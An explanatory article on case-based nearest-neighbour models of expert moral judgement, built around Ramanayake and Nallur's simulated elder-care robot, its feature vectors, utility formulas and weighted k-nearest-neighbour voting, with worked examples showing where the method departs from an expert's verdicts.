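# Case-based nearest-neighbour models of expert moral judgement

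## What a case-based model of moral judgement is

A case-based model of moral judgement is a computer program that stores situations an expert has already judged and judges a new situation by finding the stored ones most like it. The situations can be minor. For example, a robot reminds an elderly resident to take a medicine, and the resident acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker, only record it, or remind the resident again. A report may protect the resident's health. But the resident may have skipped the medicine deliberately, not forgotten it, and then a report treats an adult's decision as a fault. A good carer would want to know which medicine it was and how often this has happened before generalising.

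The bathroom dilemma has the same structure but higher stakes. Ramanayake and Nallur, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), describe a robot that follows a resident who lives alone and records daily activities so that others can look for signs of cognitive trouble. The resident goes into the bathroom and orders the robot not to follow. Bathroom stays average 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, and this one has passed 15. The robot can stay outside, go in, or go to its charging station. If it stays outside, the resident may be left lying on the floor, but going in would override a clear instruction about the most private room in the house. The choice also depends on the resident's health and medical history and the robot's battery level.

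A designer's natural response is to write a rule, such as that the robot never enters a room the resident has put off limits. The rule has no time limit, so a robot that obeys it will wait outside forever. The designer could add an exception, and Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, consider one for a similar problem, in which a robot can't tell whether a patient is asleep or unconscious. The exception lets the robot set privacy aside after ten minutes without any body movement. They object that nobody can foresee all the situations that would call for an exception, at least outside a small closed environment. They also don't want a robot that adds up benefits and harms and breaks a rule for every small gain, which they point out would mean reckless driving in a self-driving car.

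Ramanayake and Nallur, computer scientists at University College Dublin, keep the rules and add a way to challenge them. Their case-based model is part of an ethical governor, a software layer that checks the robot's possible behaviours and recommends which are acceptable. The governor checks each behaviour against the rules, calculates numerically how it would affect the resident, and consults stored expert judgements on whether it would be acceptable even if it broke a rule. The recommendation also depends on settings for which values the robot should put first, so the stored cases don't determine it alone.

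The governor may then allow pro-social rule bending, which means deliberately departing from a rule to benefit someone other than the agent. The idea comes from research on human workplaces. E. W. Morrison, who identified the behaviour in 2006, required the violation to be intentional and aimed at other people's welfare. Ramanayake and colleagues report that 60% of the rule-breaking in her study had such a motive.

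### Reasoning from cases

Case-based reasoning is a method of solving new problems by using similar old ones. In the moral version, a *case* is a described situation with one behaviour, stored with an expert's judgement of that behaviour. The *case base* is the full set of cases, and the *query* is the new situation and behaviour to be judged. Each query contains only one behaviour, so the bathroom dilemma produces three queries at any given moment, one each for staying, entering and charging.

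Textbooks divide the method into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose the resident has been in the bathroom for 17 minutes and the query is whether the robot should go in. The program retrieves the most similar stored cases, perhaps a carer's judgement about a silent 20-minute stay, and reuses the old judgement as its answer. It then revises the answer by trying it out and correcting it if it fails, and retains the corrected result as a new case. Ramanayake and Nallur describe retrieving and reusing, but no step in which the robot corrects a verdict and stores it for later use.

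Revising is the awkward step for ethics because the outcome may not show whether a decision was right. Lockheed's CLAVIER, the earliest case-based system in successful industrial use, laid out composite parts for baking in a large oven, and people could recognise a bad layout from the bad parts it produced. When a robot has walked in on a resident who turns out to be fine, somebody still has to judge whether walking in was a mistake.

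Ramanayake and Nallur say they chose the method because a person can trace a verdict back to the cases behind it, and because it tolerates incomplete information. This tolerance matters because some information, such as a last-seen location, exists only in some situations. A program that learns rules from examples has to generalise before it meets the new situation, whereas a case-based program generalises only once a query arrives, and only as far as the query requires.

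The program uses the nearest-neighbour rule to decide which cases are "most like" the query. It represents the query and every stored case as lists of numbers for the same features, so that each is a point in a space and similar cases are close together. It then finds the K cases closest to the query and takes a vote among their verdicts. If K is 3 and the expert called the behaviour acceptable in two of the three nearest cases, a simple majority makes it acceptable in the query. Ramanayake and Nallur use three neighbours and give the nearer ones more weight. Training the model consists only of storing the cases.

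Moral philosophers have long called reasoning from cases casuistry. A casuist settles a moral question by comparing it with paradigm cases, whose correct treatment people already take as settled. For example, it is plainly right to break open the bathroom door when someone inside is shouting for help, and plainly wrong to barge in after two minutes out of curiosity. Seventeen minutes of silence falls somewhere between, so the casuist asks which settled case it resembles more, and in what respect. Casuistry peaked between about 1550 and 1650, when Jesuits used it in hearing confessions. Blaise Pascal attacked it in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) as a way of excusing the rich, and the word became an insult. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued that the method was sound and only its abuse was at fault, and medical ethicists have since used it often.

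Casuistry only partly resembles a nearest-neighbour model. A casuist has to argue that one likeness matters more than another, and an opponent can argue back, whereas the model measures likeness with a formula fixed in advance. The old complaint that casuistry reduces morality to exceptions has a fairly exact counterpart in the model, which applies the verdict from a stored exception to any query that falls near it, including some for which the expert would have rejected that verdict.

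### Where the method came from

The nearest-neighbour rule began in statistics. Evelyn Fix and J. L. Hodges, at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in *Discriminatory Analysis* (1951), a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. They wanted to decide which of two populations a new observation came from, given a sample from each. The usual procedure assumed that both populations followed some standard form, such as the bell curve, and they worried that it could go badly wrong when the assumption was false. They proposed instead to draw a region around the new observation just big enough to hold k sample points, and count how many came from each population.

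They also proved that, as the samples grow without limit, the rule's decisions agree, with a probability approaching one, with those of a statistician who knows both populations exactly. The proof requires k to grow as well, while its share of the sample shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is little help to anyone with a few dozen moral cases. Case bases will tend to be small because an expert has to judge cases one at a time, and a K fixed at 3 doesn't meet the proof's condition however many cases one collects. The rule's performance on small samples was still an open problem, which Fix and Hodges (1952) took up in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a sequel with the same main title.

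Case-based reasoning has a separate origin. Roger Schank and his students at Yale developed it in the early 1980s out of attempts to model human memory. One of the students, Janet Kolodner, built CYRUS, one of the first case-based systems, on Schank's theory of how memory reorganises itself with experience. She later wrote a standard textbook on case-based reasoning. The two halves of the moral model were therefore developed for different purposes. Schank's group was interested in how people remember and reason, while Fix and Hodges wanted to classify observations with few errors, whether or not anyone thinks that way.

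*Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain* (Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, 2009) is an early proposal to give software agents ethics this way. In its hypothetical example, an automated shop assistant aims to increase income. A customer wants an item with properties a, b and c. The shop has only one with a, b and d, and the assistant makes the sale by concealing the difference. Afterwards the customer reports average pleasure (0.6) of average duration (0.6), and high displeasure (0.8) of low duration (0.4). The program multiplies each amount by its duration and subtracts displeasure from pleasure, which gives 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04. The table of meanings labels any score below 0.2 "full unethical". The assistant stores the episode with its score and avoids the same deception in similar situations later.

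Concealing the defect does seem wrong, so the example gives the result one would hope for, but for an odd reason. The customer's pleasure slightly outweighed the displeasure, and the action counts as fully unethical only because of where the designers put the cut-off. The verdicts stored in the cases were calculated with a formula, not made by experts, so a program that retrieves them can't give better verdicts than the formula did.

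Ramanayake and Nallur use expert judgement in that role. *A Computational Architecture for a Pro-Social Rule Bending Agent* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2021) presents the design as work in progress. The elder-care implementation followed in 2023, and they knew of no earlier agent capable of pro-social rule bending. In Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), they adjusted the robot's character to suit different care settings, again in simulation, and asked ethicists to assess its responses.

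### Three claims one might make for such a model

Suppose the model returns "acceptable" for a robot going into the bathroom. Its builder might be claiming that the expert would give the same verdict, that the model reached the verdict by reasoning as the expert does, or that the verdict is right and the robot should go in. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Prediction is the easiest of them to test. A researcher can present new situations to the expert and the model separately and count how often they agree. Ramanayake and Nallur define their case base's purpose as prediction, saying it is to "return the absolute or approximate expert opinion". They had an experienced elder-care practitioner validate the case base, which is worth doing, but checking the stored answers doesn't show how well the model will answer queries that aren't in the case base.

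A model that agrees with the carer in every test may still not reason like the carer. The robot in the 2023 simulation loses 0.2 units of charge every half minute while it waits. If every test begins with a full battery of 100 units as the door closes, a charge of 94 means that 15 minutes have passed. A model that used only the battery level, and approved entry below 94, would match a carer who thinks 15 minutes is too long, even though the carer never considered the battery. But if the robot arrived half charged, the model would approve of its following the resident straight in.

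A real case base holds more than one number per case, so one can look for differences between expert and model by changing a single feature at a time and checking whether their judgements change together. This is a harder test than counting agreements. Ramanayake and Nallur also store an *intention* with each judgement, the value it was mainly about, such as wellbeing. This gives the model more to get right, but the intention is a second answer for the model to copy from neighbouring cases, and the case base doesn't record how the carer reached either answer. Traceability has a similar limit. The three cases behind a verdict accurately show how the program reached it, but the carer may have been thinking about something else, such as how the resident's voice sounded through the door.

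The claim that the verdict is right needs yet another kind of support. If carers have worked short-staffed for years and become too quick to walk in on people, a model that predicts them more accurately will reproduce that fault more closely. If two experienced carers disagree about the same 17 minutes, one could build a perfect predictor of each, but the two predictors can't both be right about whether the robot should enter. A model might also fail to predict a biased expert because its answer was better than the expert's.

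The outcome of a decision is probably a poor test of whether it was right. In one simulated run, the robot goes in and the resident is fine. Ramanayake and Nallur count this against their system, because it violated the resident's autonomy and gained nothing. That may be too harsh. A careful nurse who knew only that the stay had been unusually long might also have gone in, and few people would call that a bad decision just because it turned out to be unnecessary. Consulting ethicists, as Ramanayake and Nallur did in 2024, is a better test, because ethicists can give reasons and other people can dispute them.

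If there are good grounds for trusting a carer's judgement in situations like these, there is also some reason to trust a model that reliably predicts it. The grounds for trusting the carer have to come from outside the case base, which records what the carer said but not whether the carer was right.

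## Describing a moral situation as a feature vector

The model compares numbers, so someone first has to turn the scene outside the bathroom door into numbers. The result is a *feature vector*, an ordered list in which each position has a fixed meaning. If the positions are minutes out of sight, battery level and past emergencies, then (17, 93, 0) describes a resident who has been behind the door for 17 minutes, a well-charged robot and no past emergencies. Anything that isn't on the list can't affect the verdict.

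Ramanayake and Nallur build each case from perception data, computed utilities and the behaviour under consideration. They mention many variables that affect the robot's decision but don't list the ones the case base stores. The bathroom paper links to its source code, which should contain the exact list, but the link did not open in October 2026. The variables below come from the published descriptions, and it is unclear which of them enter the distance calculation and in what form.

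### What the robot senses and what it looks up

In the bathroom simulation, the robot moves on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It can see three squares in any direction but not through walls. When the resident is behind a wall, the robot's main information is how long ago and where it last saw them. Its information also includes its battery level. In the medication dilemma, the robot's information includes whether the resident acknowledged the reminder, whether they then took the medicine, and how many follow-up reminders it has given.

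Instructions are also perception data, and the simulated robot accepts one only when it can see the person giving it. An order to stay out of the bathroom holds until the same resident tells the robot to continue following. A resident who has fallen in the bathroom, out of the robot's sight, therefore can't lift the ban by calling for it, and a shout of "I'm fine" adds nothing to the feature vector. A carer outside the bathroom would hear both and would probably give them more weight than anything else.

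The robot gets other facts, about its surroundings and the resident's history, from a database. For the bathroom dilemma, these include the number of past emergencies, a health score between 0 and 1, and the average and standard deviation of the length of the resident's bathroom stays. In *A Virtuous Care-Robot?*, Ramanayake and Nallur add the number of consecutive missed doses and the medicine's impact for the medication dilemma. The impact is low for a painkiller, medium for a blood-pressure medicine and high for insulin.

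Some of these numbers mean little without the others. A stay of 17 minutes is long for someone who averages 10 and short for someone who averages 20. A case base that stored the minutes but not the average would match these two residents to each other. A designer could store both numbers, or combine them into one by calculating how many standard deviations the stay is above the average. With a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the first resident scores 1.4 and the second −0.6. The combined number is easier to compare across residents, but it assumes that a stay is worrying only to the extent that it's unusual for that person.

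### Computed utilities

A computed utility estimates how far a behaviour serves some value. The bathroom robot has three, for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and the robot's own availability (having enough charge to be of use). It recalculates all three for every possible behaviour at every step of the simulation.

Autonomy comes from a short list of fixed scores. Across the two dilemmas, Ramanayake and Nallur use these:

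| What the robot does | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obeys the resident's instruction | 1 |
| Only records the missed medicine | 0.5 |
| Acts when the resident has given no instruction | 0 |
| Reminds the resident again | −0.1 × number of follow-ups |
| Disobeys an instruction, or reports to a care worker | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains the resident | −1 |

The designers made moral judgements when they chose these numbers, before any expert gave an opinion. Under their formula, seven follow-up reminders reduce the resident's autonomy as much as one report to a care worker, and ten reduce it as much as holding the resident down. Few carers would accept the second equivalence. The designers presumably never meant the formula to cover ten reminders, but the program will still apply it to ten.

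The wellbeing score in the bathroom depends on how long the resident has been out of sight. If the robot heads for the place where it last saw the resident, which here in effect means going in, the score is a flat 0.7. For any other behaviour it is

W = 2 / (1 + e^x) − 1, where x = h × (1 − t) × (T − (A + S)) / 2

T is the time out of sight, A and S are the average and standard deviation of the resident's stays, and h is the health score. The number of past emergencies, p, enters the formula through t = 1 / (1 + e^(p − 2)). The simulation counts time in half-minute steps, so an average of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 become A = 20 and S = 10. With these values, W is positive until 15 minutes (30 steps), when it reaches zero, and negative afterwards. For a resident with h = 1 and no past emergencies, W is 0.29 after 10 minutes, −0.12 after 17 and −0.29 after 20.

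Past emergencies make the curve steeper on both sides of the 15-minute mark. At 17 minutes, three past emergencies lower the score from −0.12 to −0.62, as one would want. But at 10 minutes, they raise it from 0.29 to 0.95, so a history of emergencies makes the early part of the stay look safer.

The health score has a similar problem. The simulation's normal case sets h to 1, which suggests that 1 means good health. Halving h raises the 20-minute score from −0.29 to −0.15, so a frailer resident appears to be in less danger after a long silence.

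Ramanayake and Nallur say they made these functions for the simulator and that a real robot would need more accurate ones, so the details don't count against the general design. They do give a reason to store the raw count of past emergencies alongside the utility, because a carer's verdict about a resident who has fallen three times is then stored with the three falls as well as with a score that gets their effect partly wrong. But the same information then counts twice, which can change which cases are nearest.

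Availability falls with the battery level b. The basic score is 1.25 − 28.125 / (b + 12.5), which gives 1 for a full battery, 0.5 at 25%, 0 at 10% and −1 when the battery is empty. When the basic score is below 0.4, the program gives going to the charging station a bonus equal to the score's absolute value. At 20% charge this doubles the score from 0.38 to 0.77. At 10% the basic score and the bonus are both zero, so going to charge scores no better than standing still. The advantage returns below 10%.

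### The behaviour, and the two answers stored with it

The rest of the vector is the behaviour. Vectors for the same situation share perception and background data but differ in the behaviour and its utilities.

Suppose the bathroom has been silent for 17 minutes and the battery is at 93%. Staying outside gets an autonomy score of 1, a wellbeing score of −0.12 and an availability score of 0.98. Going in gets −0.7, 0.7 and 0.98. Going to charge has the same three utilities as staying outside, because it also obeys the instruction and leaves the resident out of sight, and the battery is too full for the bonus. The vectors for staying outside and going to charge therefore differ only in their behaviour entry, even though a carer could easily accept the robot waiting by the door and object to it leaving to charge a nearly full battery.

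Each case also stores the behaviour's *acceptability* to the expert and the *intention*, or main value, behind that judgement. The model tries to predict both for the query. An expert might call going in after 17 minutes acceptable, with wellbeing as the intention, and going in after two minutes unacceptable, with autonomy as the intention. Neither acceptability nor intention belongs in the feature vector, because the query has no value for either until the model predicts it.

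The intention can distinguish judgements that acceptability alone would merge. A carer who approves of the robot leaving for the charging station may want to give the resident some privacy, or to make sure the robot will still be working tonight. If the battery is nearly full, only privacy makes much sense as the reason. The intention presumably also helps the governor apply its settings for which values come first. In a longer preprint of the bathroom paper, Ramanayake and Nallur explain that a rule-breaking behaviour gets a high desirability score only if the expert opinion and the robot's settings both favour it. Knowing which value the expert had in mind helps to check whether the two agree.

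### Numbers, grades and categories

Minutes, battery levels and counts of missed doses are already numbers, so they only need scaling before they go into the vector. The scaling determines how much a minute counts relative to a percentage point of charge. Other features start as words and have to be converted to numbers. Ramanayake and Nallur don't explain how they do this, but a few standard methods exist.

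A feature with ordered grades, such as medicine impact, can be coded as 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high. This keeps the order but also makes the two steps equal, so a painkiller differs from a blood-pressure medicine as much as a blood-pressure medicine differs from insulin. Nobody has measured whether the steps are equal. The choice of spacing is a claim about how much worse one omission is than another, and a pharmacist might prefer 0, 1 and 5 because missing insulin can put someone in hospital within days.

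The same method fails for categories with no order. Suppose a designer codes staying outside as 0, going in as 1 and going to charge as 2. The program will treat staying outside as twice as far from going to charge as from going in, although the numbers are only labels. The usual remedy, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own position in the vector, which holds a 1 if the category applies and a 0 otherwise. Staying outside becomes (1, 0, 0), going in (0, 1, 0) and going to charge (0, 0, 1). Any two different behaviours are then the same straight-line distance apart, about 1.41.

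When the behaviour is one feature in the vector, a verdict on one behaviour can still influence a query about another. If two vectors are otherwise close enough, a stored judgement that waiting outside is acceptable could count as a vote for going in, which is nearly the opposite of what the expert meant. A designer can prevent this by comparing the query only with cases that have the same behaviour, but this leaves fewer cases to search. If 60 cases are spread evenly over three behaviours, each query can be compared with only 20.

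For the central dilemmas this trade-off seems worthwhile, because the expert's verdict of "acceptable" applies to a particular behaviour. There may be exceptions. For example, reminding the resident a second time is so similar to reminding them a third time that a verdict on one should probably inform the other, and a feature that counts follow-ups can record the difference.

### When a feature is missing

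Case-based reasoning can handle incomplete information only if the designer specifies how to treat missing values, because a distance formula can't subtract a number from a blank. Ramanayake and Nallur don't describe their method for this.

The simplest policy is to skip any feature that either case lacks and compare the rest. For example, in one case the resident has been out of sight for 17 minutes, the battery is at 93% and there are no past emergencies. In a second case the battery and the emergencies are the same, but the resident is in plain view, so the time out of sight is blank. Once the program skips the blank, the remaining features all match and the distance between the cases is zero. Averaging over the remaining features doesn't help, since their differences are all zero.

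Here the last-seen time is blank because the robot can see the resident now, which is the most reassuring fact in the situation. A better encoding adds a feature that is 1 when the resident is in view and 0 otherwise, and sets the time out of sight to zero whenever the resident is in view. The last-seen location has no natural value in that case, so the program can compare locations when both cases have one and otherwise rely on the new feature.

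A blank can also mean that a fact exists but the robot doesn't have it, for example because the resident's medical record failed to load. Filling in zero would then be a mistake, because the program would treat the resident as having had no past emergencies. A designer could instead fill in the average for similar residents, or assume the largest possible difference on that feature so that missing data doesn't make two cases look alike. The second option is more cautious about matching cases, but the robot won't necessarily act more cautiously, because the added distance may rule out the one stored case in which the carer said to go in.

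### Six medication cases

The medication dilemma is small enough to write out as a table. Ramanayake and Nallur vary the medicine's impact (low, medium or high) and the number of missed doses (zero or two), which gives six situations. The expert opinion is to record the incident when the impact is low and to alert a care worker when it is medium or high.

To build vectors from these situations one needs a wellbeing score for each. In the medication robot, Ramanayake and Nallur base it on a gamma distribution, a curve with a single hump and a long tail on one side. The general formula for its height at a positive number x is

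f(x) = x^(k − 1) × e^(−x/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

Here k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it, and the denominator makes the area under it equal 1. When k is greater than 1, the peak is at (k − 1) × θ. Since x is always positive and the utilities go down to −1, the designer has to move the curve onto the utility scale. Ramanayake and Nallur skew it towards lower utility for medicines with more impact and for longer runs of missed doses, and give a follow-up reminder a fixed gain.

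A distribution can represent how much outcomes vary, which a single score can't. Skipping a painkiller or skipping insulin may turn out fine on most days, but the bad days are much worse with insulin. The medication governor checks expected risk as well as expected utility, presumably by using the distribution's spread.

For simplicity, the table below reduces each curve to its peak, the most likely value. The six peaks are for recording the incident with no follow-up reminders. They are approximations, unchecked against Ramanayake and Nallur's code or parameter settings. The table is an illustration built from the published situations and opinions, not their own case base.

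| Case | Medicine impact | Missed doses | Autonomy score of recording | Approximate wellbeing score of recording | Expert opinion | Label for "record" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0 | 0.5 | −0.52 | Record | Acceptable |
| 2 | Medium | 0 | 0.5 | −0.82 | Alert | Unacceptable |
| 3 | High | 0 | 0.5 | −0.97 | Alert | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Low | 2 | 0.5 | −0.77 | Record | Acceptable |
| 5 | Medium | 2 | 0.5 | −0.91 | Alert | Unacceptable |
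| 6 | High | 2 | 0.5 | −0.98 | Alert | Unacceptable |

The last column infers slightly more than the expert's opinions support. An expert who recommends alerting a care worker may consider recording second best rather than impermissible. The opinions also don't settle whether reminding the resident again would be acceptable, since the expert never recommends it. Six situations with three behaviours each make 18 possible cases, and the six recommendations fill in only six of them without some guesswork. To get acceptability judgements, it would be better to ask directly about each behaviour.

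One of the robot's rules requires it to alert a care worker whenever a resident has acknowledged a reminder but not taken the medicine. The expert disagrees with this rule in cases 1 and 4 and agrees with it in the other four, so cases 1 and 4 are the ones that could lead the governor to depart from it.

Case 4 also shows how a computed utility can mislead. Two missed painkillers score about −0.77, close to the −0.82 or so for a first missed blood-pressure tablet, but the expert would record the missed painkillers and alert a care worker about the missed tablet. On the wellbeing score alone, case 2 is the nearest neighbour of case 4, and case 1, the only other case in which recording is acceptable, is the furthest away. The score combines impact and missed doses, so a trivial medicine missed repeatedly can score about the same as a more important one missed once. In these six cases, however,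 the expert's opinion depends only on impact.

The impact grade therefore has to be in the vector along with the score. The autonomy score doesn't help, because recording gets 0.5 in every row. This doesn't show that missed doses never matter to the expert, because the table stops at two missed doses. A carer who is unconcerned by two skipped painkillers might well want to be told about the tenth.

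### What the numbers leave out

If a care worker has promised a resident not to make a fuss about skipped painkillers and the robot reports a skipped dose anyway, the vector includes neither the promise nor its breach. It also omits the resident's reasons, so a resident who forgets a tablet gets the same row of the table as one who skips it because it makes her drowsy and her grandson is visiting. Reporting likewise lowers autonomy by 0.7 whether the resident trusts the care worker on duty or dreads being scolded by her.

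*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), a study of the rule against cutting in line, suggests that such omissions matter. The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the data from the 301 who passed attention checks. Participants read short stories set in a deli, at an airport or in the queue for a bathroom, and judged whether cutting in was acceptable. They also estimated how long it would delay the line, how much it would help the person cutting in and harm those waiting, and what would happen if people were always allowed to do it.

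Awad and colleagues separate scenario variables, such as the location and the reason for cutting in, from evaluation variables that depend on them, much as the care robot has raw features and utilities computed from them. In the study, however, people supplied the evaluations and could take into account anything they noticed in the story, whereas the robot's utilities can reflect only what the designers put into the formulas.

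Awad and colleagues also argue that people consider more than outcomes. A deli customer who wants a glass of tap water can usually go to the front of the line, but one who wants a soda probably can't, even if serving either would take just as long. And it may be fine to take coffee grounds from a colleague's desk if the colleague would agree to it, despite the rule against taking other people's things. They think people partly ask what everyone could accept, or what the person protected by the rule would consent to. The bathroom robot has no feature for what the resident would consent to. She may have said last week, "If I'm ever in there for a quarter of an hour, please come and look," but today's order not to follow produces the same vector whether or not she did.

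A designer could add features to the vector, such as a yes-or-no entry for whether the resident has agreed to be checked on. The nearest-neighbour method allows this, and it works at least for consent, because a care home can ask about it once and store the answer in the database. Adding this entry would probably improve the robot more than making the wellbeing formula more precise.

A feature vector works less well for reasons and promises. The robot may have no way to find out why someone skipped a tablet. A promise is hard to record as a yes or no, because its force depends on who made it, what it covered, and whether the resident would still want it kept now that she may be lying on the floor. Each new feature is also missing from every case the expert has already judged, so somebody has to go back and ask for its value. The number of possible situations grows quickly as features are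 added. An expert might have the patience to judge 50 cases, but ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations.

A coarse description also has drawbacks. Ramanayake and Nallur tested how the robot's ability to handle unfamiliar situations depends on how precisely the case base represents a scenario. The robot did well at moderate to high precision. More varied cases also generally improved its performance, but not when precision was below 10%, so variety doesn't make up for a description that is too coarse.

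The objection to writing exceptions into the rules was that nobody can foresee every situation that would call for one. Choosing features in advance also requires foresight, but less of it. The designer of a case base only has to guess that past emergencies might matter, because the expert's verdicts determine how many of them justify opening the door after how many minutes. Neither system, however, can account for a consideration that nobody thought to list.

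The case base can reveal some of these gaps. If an expert gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical vectors, either the expert was inconsistent or something outside the vector made the difference, and one can ask the expert which. If a carer answers "she'd told us to come in", for example, permission to enter can be added as a feature.

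## How the nearest stored cases produce a verdict

Once the situations are lists of numbers, finding a verdict takes only arithmetic. For each behaviour the robot is considering, the program goes through five steps:

1. It encodes the query, writing the situation and the behaviour as a feature vector with the same features and scaling as the stored cases.
2. It computes the distance from the query to every case in the case base.
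3. It keeps the K nearest cases and ignores the rest.
4. It counts each of these as a vote for the verdict the expert gave, with more weight for nearer cases.
5. It returns the acceptability with the most weight behind it, along with an intention.

In the bathroom robot, Ramanayake and Nallur set K to 3. A case more than 0.2 from the query gets a weight of one divided by its distance, and any nearer case gets a weight of 5. The medication robot also has a K of 3, but its fixed weight is 10 and applies within a distance of 0.1. Since 1/0.2 is 5 and 1/0.1 is 10, the weight doesn't jump at the boundary, and a single formula covers both robots:

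weight = min(1/d, c)

Here d is the distance and c is a ceiling, 5 for the bathroom and 10 for the medicines, so the method is inverse-distance voting with a limit on each case's weight. Without the ceiling, the program would divide by zero whenever a query matched a stored case exactly, and a case at a distance of 0.001 would get a weight of 1,000 and decide almost any vote alone. The drawback is that all cases close enough to reach the ceiling get the same weight, so the bathroom robot counts an identical case no more than one that is 0.2 away.

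A distance of 0.2 between two situations could mean a difference of two minutes in the bathroom or of twenty, depending on the distance measure and the scaling. Ramanayake and Nallur specify neither, and their source code is unavailable. The example below uses straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each feature, but other measures can give different verdicts.

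### A worked example

Suppose the resident, who has no past emergencies, has been in the bathroom for 17 minutes, and the query is whether the robot may go in. To keep the arithmetic short, the vectors have only two features: minutes out of sight divided by 30, and past emergencies divided by 4. The case base holds five invented cases, all about whether the robot may go in.

| Minutes out of sight | Past emergencies | Carer's verdict on going in | Intention | Distance from query | Weight |
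|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | Unacceptable | Autonomy | 0 | 5 |
| 17 | 1 | Acceptable | Wellbeing | 0.25 | 4 |
| 26 | 0 | Acceptable | Wellbeing | 0.30 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0 | Unacceptable | Autonomy | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 29 | 2 | Acceptable | Wellbeing | 0.64 | 1.56 |

The 29-minute case differs from the query by 12/30 = 0.4 on time and 2/4 = 0.5 on emergencies, so its distance is √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.64. Each of the other cases differs from the query on at most one feature, so its distance is that difference.

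Only the top three rows vote. "Acceptable" gets 4 + 3.33 = 7.33 and "unacceptable" gets 5, so the program returns "acceptable", with wellbeing as the intention. But the top row is identical to the query, and in that case the carer said the robot should stay out.

The carer's verdicts are sound. After 17 minutes she would leave a resident with no history of emergencies alone but check on one with such a history, and by 26 minutes she would check on either. The program uses the two cases she deliberately treated differently to reach a verdict that contradicts hers.

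### When an exact match loses

In the bathroom robot, an exact match loses when the other two neighbours both oppose it and their weights add up to more than 5. The total is always more than 5 if both are nearer than 0.4, because each then weighs more than 1/0.4 = 2.5. In the medication robot, the two weights have to add up to more than 10, which they always do if both neighbours are nearer than 0.2.

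These distances are sufficient but not necessary. If one opponent of an exact match in the bathroom robot is at distance 0.25, with a weight of 4, the other needs a weight above 1, which it has at any distance below 1. An opponent within 0.2 ties with the exact match by itself, and the third neighbour then decides the verdict from any distance, even if it is a case about a different behaviour. With one-hot encoding, a case that matches the query in everything except the behaviour is about 1.41 away and has a weight of 0.71, which is enough to break a 5–5 tie.

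The ceiling on a case's weight puts Ramanayake and Nallur's method between plain inverse-distance voting and equal voting. Under plain inverse-distance voting, an exact match would have unlimited weight, so only another exact match could outvote it. If the three nearest cases had equal votes, any two neighbours with the opposite verdict would outvote an exact match, however distant they were.

It can be reasonable to let the neighbours outvote an exact match. An expert who judges dozens of cases will probably make a mistake in at least one, and the neighbours can override it. Also, if the carer said no at 17 minutes because she could hear the resident singing, and the vector doesn't record singing, her verdicts on similar cases may be a better guide to a silent bathroom than her verdict on the matching one.

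But the vote treats a slip and a deliberate distinction the same way. In a small case base that an experienced practitioner has checked, a deliberate distinction seems more likely. The case base is also supposed to return the expert's opinion, which it already contains when a query exactly matches a stored case. So an exact match should probably win by default. A designer could have the program look for one before holding the vote, and send the stored case back to the expert if its neighbours would have outvoted it. The expert can then correct a real slip, which would otherwise keep affecting nearby queries.

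A special rule for exact matches is too narrow on its own, because at 17.5 minutes the query no longer matches any case exactly and the vote again lets the robot in. Raising the ceiling helps more. With a ceiling of 5, the robot already has permission at 16 minutes, earlier than the carer's refusal at 17. Raising the ceiling to 10 with the same five cases delays permission until 20.5 minutes, a sensible point between that refusal and her approval at 26.

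The higher ceiling also gives a mistaken verdict more influence over queries close to it. Whether the higher ceiling is worthwhile depends on how often the expert makes mistakes, which one can estimate by giving the expert some of the same cases again a few weeks later.

### Scores, yes-or-no answers and intentions

The papers on the two robots treat acceptability in some places as a score and in others as a yes-or-no answer, and this choice can change the verdict. Suppose the expert scores behaviours from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as acceptable, and three equally distant neighbours have scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. If the program converts each score to a yes or no and then takes a vote, the behaviour is acceptable by two votes to one. If it averages the scores first, the result is 0.4, which is unacceptable. Converting first loses the difference in strength between the expert's mild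 approval in two cases and firm objection in the third.

The lost detail can affect what the robot does. When the governor recommends more than one behaviour, the bathroom robot chooses by its own priorities, which Ramanayake and Nallur set as charging if the battery is below 5% and otherwise following the resident. If the governor recommends both waiting outside, which is plainly acceptable, and going in, which is only just acceptable, the robot will go in. The medication robot is safer in this respect because it puts the resident's commands first when it has several recommendations.

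In the worked example, 59% of the weight is behind "acceptable". This percentage measures how far the neighbouring verdicts agree, given their distances. It is not a score for how acceptable going in is, or for how strongly the carer would feel about it, since she may have been certain in all three cases.

The program also has to choose an intention by vote, and it isn't clear how it counts the votes. Suppose the query is whether the robot may leave for the charging station. The nearest case, with a weight of 4, has the verdict "unacceptable" for the sake of wellbeing. The next, with a weight of 3, has "acceptable" for availability, and the last, with a weight of 2, has "acceptable" for autonomy. "Acceptable" wins by 5 to 4. If the program counts intentions separately, wellbeing wins with 4, and the answer is that the robot may leave for the sake of the resident's wellbeing. No expert gave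 that answer, and the expert in the nearest case gave wellbeing as the reason the robot may not leave.

A designer can avoid this by counting intentions only among the cases on the winning side, which in this example gives availability as the intention. If the count also includes cases on the losing side, a robot set to favour wellbeing could treat an objection based on wellbeing as support when the governor compares the answer with the robot's value settings.

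### Ties and the choice of K

With three equal votes and two possible verdicts, a tie is impossible. Weighted votes can tie, for example when an exact match has one verdict and two cases at a distance of exactly 0.4 have the other, but this is rare. A tie for third-nearest case is a more practical problem. In the worked example, after 15.5 minutes the 5-minute case and the 26-minute case are both 0.35 from the query. If the program keeps the 5-minute case, the verdict is that going in is unacceptable, by 7.86 to 3.92, but if it keeps the 26-minute case, the verdict is acceptable, by 6.78 to 5.

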